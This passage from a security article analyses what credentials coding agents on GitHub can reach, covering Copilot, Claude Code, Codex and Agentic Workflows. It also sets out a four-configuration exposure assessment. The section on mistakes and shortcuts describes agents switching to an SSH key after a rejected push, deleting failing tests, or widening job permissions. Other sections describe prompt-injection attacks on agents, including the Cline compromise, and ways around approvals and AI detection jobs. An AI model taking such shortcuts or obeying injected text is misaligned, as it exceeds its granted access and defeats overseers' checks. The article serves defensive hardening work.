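Some users have seen stricter behaviour. In a GitHub forum thread, *Workflows triggered by github-copilot-agent no longer have access to secrets*, a developer reported that a workflow had stopped receiving Actions secrets on Copilot's pull requests, and reproduced the change in a clean test repository. Another user replied that GitHub had made the change on purpose, but the thread contains no official confirmation. A company can check the setup log of each job in its own runs, which shows the source of the job's secrets. Until it has done so, it should rely on GitHub's warning and assume that the secrets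 are accessible.

### Claude Code and Codex in the cloud

A cloud session of Claude Code runs on a virtual machine, with a proxy between it and GitHub. The machine holds only a limited credential, which the proxy checks and replaces with the real GitHub token. According to Anthropic, the proxy rejects tag pushes, branch deletions, and API requests for repositories that aren't attached to the session. It doesn't limit which branches a push can update, and Anthropic advises customers to set those limits with GitHub's branch rules.

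Anthropic's earlier description of the proxy included, as an example, a check that the session was pushing only to its configured branch. A team that relied on that description when setting up its repository should review which branches it protects.

If the example company used such a session, the agent could not start a release by pushing a version tag. It could still push a side branch whose workflow requests the npm token, if the real credential behind the proxy can change workflow files. That credential may be very broad, because a developer can connect GitHub with the command /web-setup, which copies the GitHub token from the gh command-line tool to Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic, sessions the developer starts can then access any repository the token can. Although the proxy hides the GitHub token from the agent, the agent can still do most of what the token allows.

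Codex's cloud version gives some secrets to a setup script, which can use them to install what the project needs, and removes them before the agent starts work. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* adds that the agent has no network access by default, although the customer can allow some or all of it. Without network access, the agent has difficulty sending a secret anywhere. These limits don't apply to the GitHub runner that later executes the code Codex wrote.

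### Secrets meant for agents

An agent may need its own credentials, for instance to download a company's private packages while testing a change. GitHub now stores these separately from the pipeline's secrets, in a category called Agents. GitHub's *Configure secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* explains that Copilot receives the Agents secrets and none of the Actions secrets. In the example repository, Copilot could therefore work without having the npm token, the database password or the cloud key in its working environment.

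The new category separates the agent's credentials from the pipeline's, but it doesn't hide them from the agent. Copilot receives most of them as environment variables, which any command it runs can read. Secrets whose names begin with COPILOT_MCP_ instead go only to MCP servers, programs that give an agent access to outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol.

A person or program managing these secrets through GitHub's API can see their names but not their values, according to GitHub's *Endpoints de API REST para segredos de agentes*. Fine-grained tokens also need a separate permission for these secrets.

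Before this change, administrators had to configure each repository separately. GitHub's *More flexible secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* presents sharing secrets and variables across any or all of an organization's repositories as one of the main benefits. Sharing is convenient for a package-download token, but it also makes it easy to repeat the mistake the example company made with its cloud key.

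Anthropic's "network secrets" let an agent use a key without reading it. A proxy adds the key to a request after the request has left the session's machine, so the agent can't leak the key. The proxy never does this for requests to npm, PyPI and several other public registries, so nobody can use a network secret to publish there. For other services, the agent can still do whatever the key allows.

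### Claude Code in a pipeline job

When someone mentions @claude in an issue or pull request, Claude Code Action runs Claude Code in a GitHub Actions job to carry out the request. The person normally needs write access to the repository, and other bots can't start the job unless the workflow's author allows them. Anthropic's sample workflow gives the job's GITHUB_TOKEN write access to code, issues and pull requests, and lets the job request OIDC tokens.

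The action normally pushes as the Claude GitHub App, so its pushes start workflows. If the workflow's author gives it GITHUB_TOKEN instead, its pushes mostly don't start workflows. Anthropic advises teams whose tests don't run to remove GITHUB_TOKEN, which gets the tests running but also lets the agent's code run without approval.

The Claude app requests write access to code, workflow runs and workflow files, among other things. All of Anthropic's GitHub features share the app, and customers have to accept all of its permissions together. *Security*, the action's security document, lists the workflow permission as intended for future features. A company that doesn't want to grant it can create its own app with access only to code, issues and pull requests.

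The action uses a short-lived app token that works in only one repository. By default, Claude pushes its changes to a new branch and posts a link that a person can use to open a pull request. But any workflow that runs on every push will have started before the pull request is opened.

An agent that runs in a job can also reach all the job's secrets, including the key that its AI model usage is billed to.

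### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub designed Agentic Workflows on the assumption that the agent might misbehave. A developer writes instructions in ordinary language along with some settings, and GitHub's tool turns them into a workflow. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes how that workflow divides the work between jobs:

1. The agent's job can read the repository but can't change it. The agent edits its own copy, and the job saves the edits as a patch, a file that lists the changes.
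2. A detection job gives the patch to another AI agent, which looks for leaked secrets and malicious code. This job has no write access either. If it finds a problem, the workflow stops.
3. A third job, which has write access but doesn't run the agent, applies the patch to a new branch and opens a pull request.

By default, the agent's job doesn't receive the repository's secrets. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes keeping even the AI model's access token in a separate container and limiting which internet addresses the agent can contact. GitHub acknowledges that an agent without secrets is less useful, and that coding work needs broad access to compilers and other programs. As a compromise, it lets the agent use programs installed on the runner but hides or write-protects much of the machine.

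The job that writes also refuses patches that change certain files, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*. These are anything in the .github directory (including the workflows), dependency lists such as package.json, and the files that instruct AI agents. A single run can normally open only one pull request, with at most 100 changed files.

This closes the direct route, because the agent can't add a request for the npm token. It also closes part of the indirect one, because the agent can't add a package whose installation script would run on the build machine. The agent can still change the library's tests and source code, which the pipeline runs, because blocking those changes would make a coding agent pointless. The remaining protection is that the pull request doesn't automatically start the project's tests.

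Many teams will want the tests to start automatically. GitHub's *Triggering CI* tells them to create a personal access token that can write to the repository and to store it as a secret. In the example, the test job would then run the agent's unreviewed code with access to the database password. The company would also have added another write token to its pipeline secrets.

Workflow authors can loosen other parts of the design. GitHub notes that if they pass secrets to the agent's tools or give its job direct write access, the checks on the agent's patch don't cover everything the agent can do. They can also let the agent's job request OIDC tokens, which GitHub allows as an exception to its read-only rule because an OIDC token can't change the repository. But the token could still give access to a cloud account or package registry whose rules accept that job.

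The detection job is probably the least dependable part. By default, it uses the same AI engine as the agent, so text that misleads one may also mislead the other. The file checks and the separation of permissions don't depend on a model's judgement. A company can also require human approval by placing an environment with required reviewers before the job that writes.

### Prompt injection

An agent's write access can cause harm when an outsider places instructions where the agent will read them (prompt injection), when someone steals the agent's token, or when the agent makes a mistake or takes a shortcut nobody wanted. The best public evidence of prompt injection comes from pipelines.

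An agent can undermine GitHub's separation between outsiders' commands and jobs that hold credentials. When a job uses an agent to read new issues, an outsider's text starts the job and may also determine what it does, even though the outsider hasn't changed any code. The agent is then the confused deputy. The attack on Nx was similar, except that an ordinary script, rather than an AI model, ran the text in a pull request's title.

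Several researchers have found ways around the safeguards in Claude Code Action. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* reports flaws that, depending on the workflow's permissions, could have let an attacker change code, read credentials or alter the pipeline. Tenki, which sells an AI code reviewer, adds that an outsider could have gained write access to a repository that used the action. In Anthropic's repository, an attacker could have used that access to change the action and so reach the projects that run it.

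Tenki also reports that Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues allowed any GitHub user to start the agent, and that other projects copied the example. In its security document, Anthropic calls that setting a significant risk and recommends it only for workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as one that can only label issues.

CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a flaw that the company itself found. A maintainer starts the affected workflow by adding a trusted label to an issue, and the action was supposed to ignore text that arrived after that decision. In version 1.0.185, someone with a lower role could cause a later event that moved the cut-off, so an agent with write access to the repository could read text that the maintainer had never seen.

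These reports describe what an attacker could have done, but Cline, an open-source coding agent, was actually attacked. Cline used Claude to sort the issues in its repository, and anyone could open an issue. On February 9, 2026, Adnan Khan, who had drawn attention to the reviewdog compromise, described publicly how an attacker could use text in an issue to take over the sorting job and then use the shared cache to reach the credentials of Cline's release workflow. On February 17, someone used a stolen npm token to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed another AI agent on users' computers. The attacker had probably used the route that Khan described.

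The job that sorted Cline's issues did not need to publish anything. But as at TanStack, the cache connected a job that outsiders could influence to one that held valuable credentials, so restricting the agent's own token would not have been enough.

Vendors try to remove hostile text before the agent reads it. Claude Code Action strips invisible characters and HTML comments, but its security document warns that people may find new ways around this. Limiting whose text the agent reads is more reliable. Copilot never receives comments from people without write access. In public repositories, Agentic Workflows by default shows the agent only content from owners, members and collaborators. This filter makes the agent less useful to projects that want help with issues from the public, and it doesn't protect against a hijacked collaborator's account.

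### Stolen tokens

An attacker who steals an agent's token can use it without influencing the agent. In March 2026, the security company BeyondTrust reported that Codex's cloud service had handled branch names unsafely, so someone who could choose a branch's name could run commands in Codex's container and steal its GitHub token. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by the time BeyondTrust published its report. Running an agent in a container can protect the customer's computer, but it doesn't necessarily protect the credentials inside the container.

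No public account shows an attacker using the Codex flaw. Theft of developers' tokens is far better documented, since stolen tokens were behind the GhostAction, Gheist and wfx-loot campaigns. An agent that uses a developer's login has the same kind of token that those attackers collected. The reports on those campaigns don't show how many of the stolen tokens agents had been using.

Hosted agents keep that token off the machine where the agent runs commands, but the vendor then holds a copy. Anthropic encrypts its customers' GitHub credentials and keeps them out of the session's virtual machine. This makes it much harder for a malicious package or an injected instruction to steal the token from a session. However, the developer also has to trust the vendor with the token and consider the vendor's copy when revoking access.

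### Mistakes and unwanted shortcuts

An agent can also cause damage when nobody is attacking it. It might commit a password it found in a settings file, push to the wrong branch, or change a workflow so that it runs on more events than the developer intended. In its description of Agentic Workflows, GitHub raises the concern that an agent could commit an API token, but doesn't report that this has happened. There appears to be no published case of an agent accidentally exposing a pipeline's secrets or releasing a package.

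That may partly reflect how organizations report incidents. A company has little reason to publish a mistake that it fixed the same afternoon .

Unlike a mistake, a shortcut does serve the agent's task, but in a way the developer would have refused. Suppose GitHub rejects a push because the agent's token can't change workflow files. An agent that can run commands on the developer's laptop could switch to an SSH key, as human developers often do, and the push would probably succeed. It might also get past a failing test by deleting it, or give a job broader permissions after finding an error in the log about missing ones.

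GitHub's engineers write that agents are "determined to accomplish their tasks by any means" and know a surprising number of tricks for it. The claim is worth taking seriously because these engineers run such agents, but they give no examples or counts. As with honest mistakes, no published account seems to describe an agent that reached a pipeline secret by taking a shortcut.

Filters for hostile text can't catch an agent's mistakes or shortcuts, which involve no hostile text. Limits on the credential work whatever the cause. If a side branch can't use the npm token, a push to that branch can't publish a package with it, whether the push came from an attacker, a confused agent or an overeager one.

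The cause does matter afterwards, when a company has to decide whether to replace its secrets or just correct the agent's instructions. Copilot's commits name Copilot as the author and the developer as co-author, and each links to a log of the session. Agentic Workflows records the agent's network connections and tool use. With the shared login in the example, GitHub's records show only that the developer pushed, so the company would have to rely on whatever the laptop had saved.

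### How often agents change pipeline files

Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, examined 8,031 pull requests by coding agents in 1,605 GitHub repositories. Pipeline files made up 3.25% of the agents' changes, with a share of 4.83% for Devin and 2.01% for Codex. Of the pipeline changes, 96.77% concerned GitHub Actions.

| | With pipeline changes | Without pipeline changes |
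|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged | 67.77% | 71.80% |
| Successful builds | 75.59% | 74.87% |

Maintainers accepted agents' pipeline changes almost as often as their other work, except with Copilot, whose pull requests with pipeline changes were merged 15.63 percentage points more often than those without. The build figures come from 99,930 workflow runs.

The study covers only repositories where agents had edited files in YAML, the format used for workflows and many other settings, so the share across all agents' work is probably lower. It also leaves out the indirect route, which is changing the tests and scripts that workflows run. A successful build doesn't show that a change is safe, because a workflow that passes every secret to every job will still run.

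*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) found that agents' pull requests that changed both the application and the systems that build or run it took 3.24 times as long to merge as comparable pull requests that changed only the application. The median delay rose by about 13 hours. Reviewers may have been more careful with these changes, or the changes may have been harder to test.

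Studies of pull requests also miss agents that work inside the pipeline. *GHAgentCI* (2026), a dataset published in November, starts to cover them with the histories of workflows that call coding agents.

### How much access an agent needs

The best reason to give an agent broad access is to let it repair a broken pipeline without supervision. Claude Code's auto-fix feature monitors a pull request, investigates when a check fails, and pushes a correction if it finds a clear one. This works well only if each push produces a new check result. An agent may need several attempts, and if a person has to approve every run, the developer might as well make the repair. Some failures come from errors in the workflow file, and an agent that can't change workflows can diagnose them but not fix them.

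Ghaleb's figures give this argument some support, because agents' pipeline changes built successfully about as often as their other changes. GitHub also recognizes the need, and its Agentic Workflows has a setting that lets an agent's patch include workflow files, although the project must supply its own GitHub App and specify which files the agent may change.

The same figures also support withholding a standing permission. If only about one change in thirty concerns the pipeline, most tasks don't require editing workflows, yet an agent with the developer's login can always do so. An attacker can exploit that permission through an injected instruction or a stolen token, and the agent can misuse it by taking a bad shortcut, even when the task doesn't require it. A team could instead grant the permission for a particular repair and withdraw it afterwards, which is practical with a separate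 app but awkward with a shared login.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the runs that an agent can start have no access to valuable credentials. An agent usually needs test results, error logs and the ability to try again, but seldom the credential that publishes the package. A team that keeps such credentials away from side branches can let the agent push, fail and retry without approval, and have a person review the result before it reaches main. The hard cases are failures that occur only with the real credential, such as a deployment that the cloud provider rejects. For those, a team can give the agent a separate test account or have a person run the final attempt.

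## What one agent's token grants: a worked assessment

A company can work out what a token grants in practice by tracing the consequences of each push. In the example repository, what the token grants depends heavily on how the company sets up the agent.

### Tracing a token's reach

The procedure has four steps:

1. List the branches and tags that the token can push to.
2. List the jobs that those pushes start.
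3. List the credentials that code in those jobs can obtain.
4. List what each credential allows, such as publishing a package or reading a database.

If one of those credentials can push code, the company repeats the steps for that credential. It stops when a round adds nothing new.

This is the same as finding everything reachable in a small graph. The nodes are tokens, branches, tags, jobs, credentials and the systems that the credentials open. An edge from one node to another means that someone who controls the first can reach the second.

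| Edge | From | To | The edge exists if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Write token | Branch or tag | The token's permissions and the repository's rules both allow the push |
| Start | Branch or tag | Job | A push there starts the job, and the job runs files from the pushed commit |
| Receive | Job | Credential | The workflow requests the credential, or the token's holder can add the request, and no environment rule prevents it |
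| Use | Credential | Package, database, cloud account or repository | The credential's own permissions allow it |

The search always ends, because a company has a limited number of credentials and the search stops when a round finds no new ones. The tj-actions attacker in effect followed such a graph through three personal access tokens.

Some edges need a person's approval. Each target's count is the number of approvals on the route that needs the fewest, since an attacker can choose the route. An approval counts only if the agent can't give it with its own credentials.

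SpecterOps, a security company, has published a much larger graph of this kind for BloodHound, its tool for tracing how an attacker could move between accounts and systems. Some edges in the graph combine several conditions. In *GH_CanDeployToEnvironment*, for example, a reviewer has access to an environment only if they can approve deployments, including their own, and supply code from a branch that the environment accepts.

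### A: the developer's login

In configuration A, the agent uses the developer's login, which has permission to change workflow files. It can push any tag and any branch except main. Pushing to a side branch starts the test job, which receives the database password. The agent can also edit the workflow on that branch to request the npm token and the cloud key. Pushing a version tag starts the release job. None of these steps requires approval.

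The login also works in every other repository where the developer can push, so the company has to repeat the procedure in each one. Some of those repositories may hold more write tokens, such as a bot's. According to GitHub, the repo scope also covers a repository's collaborators and invitations. If the developer administers one of those repositories, the agent could invite another account to it, as the SpotBugs attacker did.

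SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for GitHub in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) describes a similar route from the company's authorised test attacks, in which control of a developer's computer led to control of a repository. That repository could use a cloud role and change software sent to other systems.

If the library's repository is public, GitHub may automatically hold a suspicious run until someone approves it. The agent couldn't give that approval with the token alone, but the company can't rely on GitHub to hold the run.

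### B: a token for one repository

In configuration B, the agent has a fine-grained token that can push code to the library's repository but can't change workflow files. The agent can no longer push to other repositories. It can't obtain the cloud key either, because none of the library's workflows requests it.

The other targets are as exposed as before. A changed test can read the database password. A version tag still starts the release job, which publishes whatever commit the agent tagged. A changed build script in that commit could also copy the npm token.

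Each job also has a GITHUB_TOKEN. If the job's settings give it write access, it is a new write token and needs another round. That round adds no further credentials, because the token works only in the same repository, can't change workflow files, and can't start the release job by pushing a tag.

Configuration B assumes that the agent can't use the developer's other credentials. If the agent runs on the developer's laptop and can use the `gh` login or an SSH key stored there, the company is still in configuration A, whatever token it intended the agent to use. The company could prevent this by running the agent in a virtual machine where the fine-grained token is the only credential.

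The agent could still reach other repositories indirectly. If their pipelines automatically install the library's newest version, they will run the agent's code alongside their own secrets. The results below count only direct access to other repositories, but a company with many projects that depend on the library should check this indirect route too.

### C: publishing and cloud credentials in an environment

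In configuration C, the agent keeps the token from B. The company moves the npm token and the cloud key into an environment that accepts jobs only from main and requires a reviewer, and deletes every other copy that the repository could use. It also protects the version tags. Because the environment rejects jobs started by tags, the company has to change its release workflow to run from main.

A release now needs a colleague to approve the change to main and a reviewer to approve the job that uses the npm token. The agent would need the same two approvals to get the token itself, which a changed build script could read once the job runs.

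One person may be able to give both approvals. GitHub's "prevent self-review" setting stops only the account that started the run from approving it. If a colleague's merge starts the release, the setting blocks that colleague but may let the developer approve the release. A company that wants two people involved should check who normally starts its releases.

The approval required for main also has a possible gap. *Granite* (2025) points out that every step in a job shares the same GITHUB_TOKEN permissions. Suppose the test job can write to pull requests because one step posts the results as a comment. A changed test would have the same permission. If the company still lets workflows approve pull requests, the test could approve the agent's change, leaving the environment's reviewer as the only remaining check.

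The agent can't get the cloud key, even through a forgotten deployment workflow on an old branch. But the database password is just as exposed as in A and B, because the tests still need it on every side branch.

### D: an agent with its own identity

In configuration D, the company stores its secrets as it did in A but gives the agent its own identity on GitHub. The agent can push to one branch and can't push tags, and someone with write access must approve each run it triggers before the run starts. The agent can change workflow files on its branch, as GitHub's Copilot agent can.

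The agent can reach none of the five targets without an approval. If it has edited the workflow, a single approved run can request the database password, the npm token and the cloud key, and publish a package. That run still can't reach other repositories. The approver therefore has to read the changed tests and scripts as well as the workflow.

An approved run can also bypass the single-branch limit, because that limit applies to the agent's identity and not to the workflow's GITHUB_TOKEN. The edited workflow can give this token write access to the repository's code, and the run could then push to other side branches or move version tags. Those pushes wouldn't start a release, but anyone who installs the library directly from a tag on GitHub could receive different code.

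GitHub Agentic Workflows has stricter defaults than this, but InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that its protections don't cover custom jobs. A company that adds such jobs has to trace them separately.

### The four results

| Target | A: developer's login | B: token for one repository | C: B with a protected environment | D: own identity and held runs |
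|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database password | No approval, through the test job | No approval, through a changed test | No approval, through a changed test | One approval, through a held run |
| npm token | No approval, through an edited workflow | No approval, through a version tag and a changed build script | Two approvals, through main and the environment | One approval, through an edited workflow |
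| Cloud key | No approval, through an edited workflow | Not reachable | Not reachable | One approval, through an edited workflow |
| Package release | No approval, through a version tag | No approval, through a version tag | Two approvals, through main and the environment | One approval, by publishing from a held run |
| Other repositories | No approval, directly with the login | Not reachable | Not reachable | Not reachable |

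The protected environment removes the most access in the example repository. Adding only the environment to A would put the npm token, the cloud key and the package release behind two approvals, as long as the developer isn't one of the environment's reviewers. The company would still have to protect the cloud key in the other repositories that use it. The environment also restricts anyone who steals a colleague's token, whereas the holds in D apply only to the agent.

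Holding the agent's runs for approval protects more targets, but a single approval gives access to all of them. Someone has to approve a run whenever the agent needs test results, perhaps several times a day, so they are likely to start approving out of habit.

Limiting the token to one repository may matter more if the developer can push to dozens of them. Withholding the workflow permission achieves much less on its own, because the developer's login would still work in the repositories that deploy the company's services. Workflows there already request the cloud key, so the agent could change a script they run instead of editing the workflows themselves.

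The company can also combine C and D. Getting the database password would then take one approval, and getting the npm token, getting the cloud key or publishing a release would each take two. If the tests used a database with nothing valuable in it, the password would expose nothing valuable in any configuration.

### Harmful code that a reviewer accepts

The agent in D can still propose a harmful change that looks like an ordinary bug fix. If a colleague approves it, the code goes into main, a maintainer includes it in the next release, and users install it. Everyone has used their access as the company intended, so tighter permissions wouldn't have stopped it.

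Adding C's environment gives another person a chance to stop the release. But that person sees that a colleague has already approved the code and may well rely on the colleague's judgement, so the two approvals give less protection than two independent reviews would.

An approval may not cover all the code that goes into main. Unless the company sets GitHub to dismiss old approvals when someone pushes new commits, the agent could get a harmless version approved and then add to it. SpecterOps includes this setting in its prepared searches for risky configurations.

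Accepted code can also lead back to the broad access in A. When other developers update their copies of main and run the tests, the agent's code runs on laptops that hold their own GitHub logins.

### Settings that change the results

The results assume that the developer isn't an administrator, because administrators can by default bypass both of C's approvals. GitHub has a setting that applies branch protection to administrators, but in live tests for SpecterOps' *Mitigating Controls* it enforced only required reviews and branch locks. Administrators could still bypass limits on who may push.

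In the same tests, someone with write access could read secrets through a workflow on a new branch unless a branch protection rule covered every branch name, restricted pushes and blocked new branches. In the example, that rule would make most developers work from forks, where their tests wouldn't receive the database password.

A branch protection rule that covers every branch can also weaken an environment. Chainguard's *Working as unexpected* reports that, under such a rule, GitHub listed a new branch as protected as soon as it was created. An environment that accepts "protected branches only" may therefore accept a branch the agent has just created. The environment in C avoids this by naming main.

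Self-hosted runners can give one job access to another job's credentials. If the company uses one machine for both the library's tests and its deployments, the agent in B may be able to obtain the cloud key from a later deployment job, even though no workflow in B requests it.

The kind of npm token matters as well. In September, GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) introduced tokens that can queue a new version but can't publish it. With one of these in A, B or D, a maintainer would also have to approve each release using two-factor authentication. Someone who copied the token could still mark versions as deprecated or move npm's version labels. One of those labels sets which version users get by default, so they could make it an old version with a known flaw. npm aims to end direct publishing in January 2027 for tokens that bypass two-factor authentication, which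 would reduce what the npm token can do in A, B and D.

If the company replaces its cloud key with OIDC, what the agent can reach depends on the cloud role's policy. Datadog Security Labs shows an AWS policy that names a repository followed by an asterisk, which accepts any branch. The agent in B could use such a role if an existing job on its branch can request an OIDC token. A policy that names an environment is safer if that environment exists and has rules. SpecterOps notes that someone who can edit a workflow can create a missing environment by naming it.

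### Checking the settings without an attack

Most of this information is in GitHub's settings and the workflow files, so nobody has to steal a secret to test the result. The first step is to find out what the agent's credentials allow. Any harmless request to GitHub's API with a classic or OAuth token returns the token's scopes in the X-OAuth-Scopes response header. The owner of a fine-grained token can check GitHub's settings to see which repositories and permissions it has.

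An administrator can then list the names of the secrets the repository can use, without seeing their values, and search the workflow files for those names. The search has to cover old branches as well as main. It should also include every event the agent can trigger, such as opening a pull request, which may still start a pull_request_target job in a private repository.

BloodHound can do much of this for a large organization. According to SpecterOps, BloodHound uses settings it has already collected to calculate who can push to each branch, without contacting GitHub again. Its prebuilt searches list secrets that people with write access can reach, tokens that cover every repository, and jobs whose GITHUB_TOKEN can change code.

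The SpecterOps model's answers need some correction for an agent. Its *GH_HasSecret* is based on the assumption that anyone who can push can also write a workflow that reads the repository's secrets. This is true for the agent in A but overstates what the token in B can do. The model also records who can create tags but doesn't treat this as a step in an attack, so it would probably miss a release started by a version tag. An administrator has to check tag triggers and npm's publishing rules by hand.

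If the company limits who can start workflows and its plan includes GitHub's evaluate mode, it can use that mode to check whether the limits cover the agent.

If it is unclear what the settings allow, the company can test them in a separate repository with a made-up secret. A job there only needs to report whether it received a value. The test repository should have the same visibility, plan and organization rules as the real one, because results can differ between private and public repositories even when their workflows are identical.
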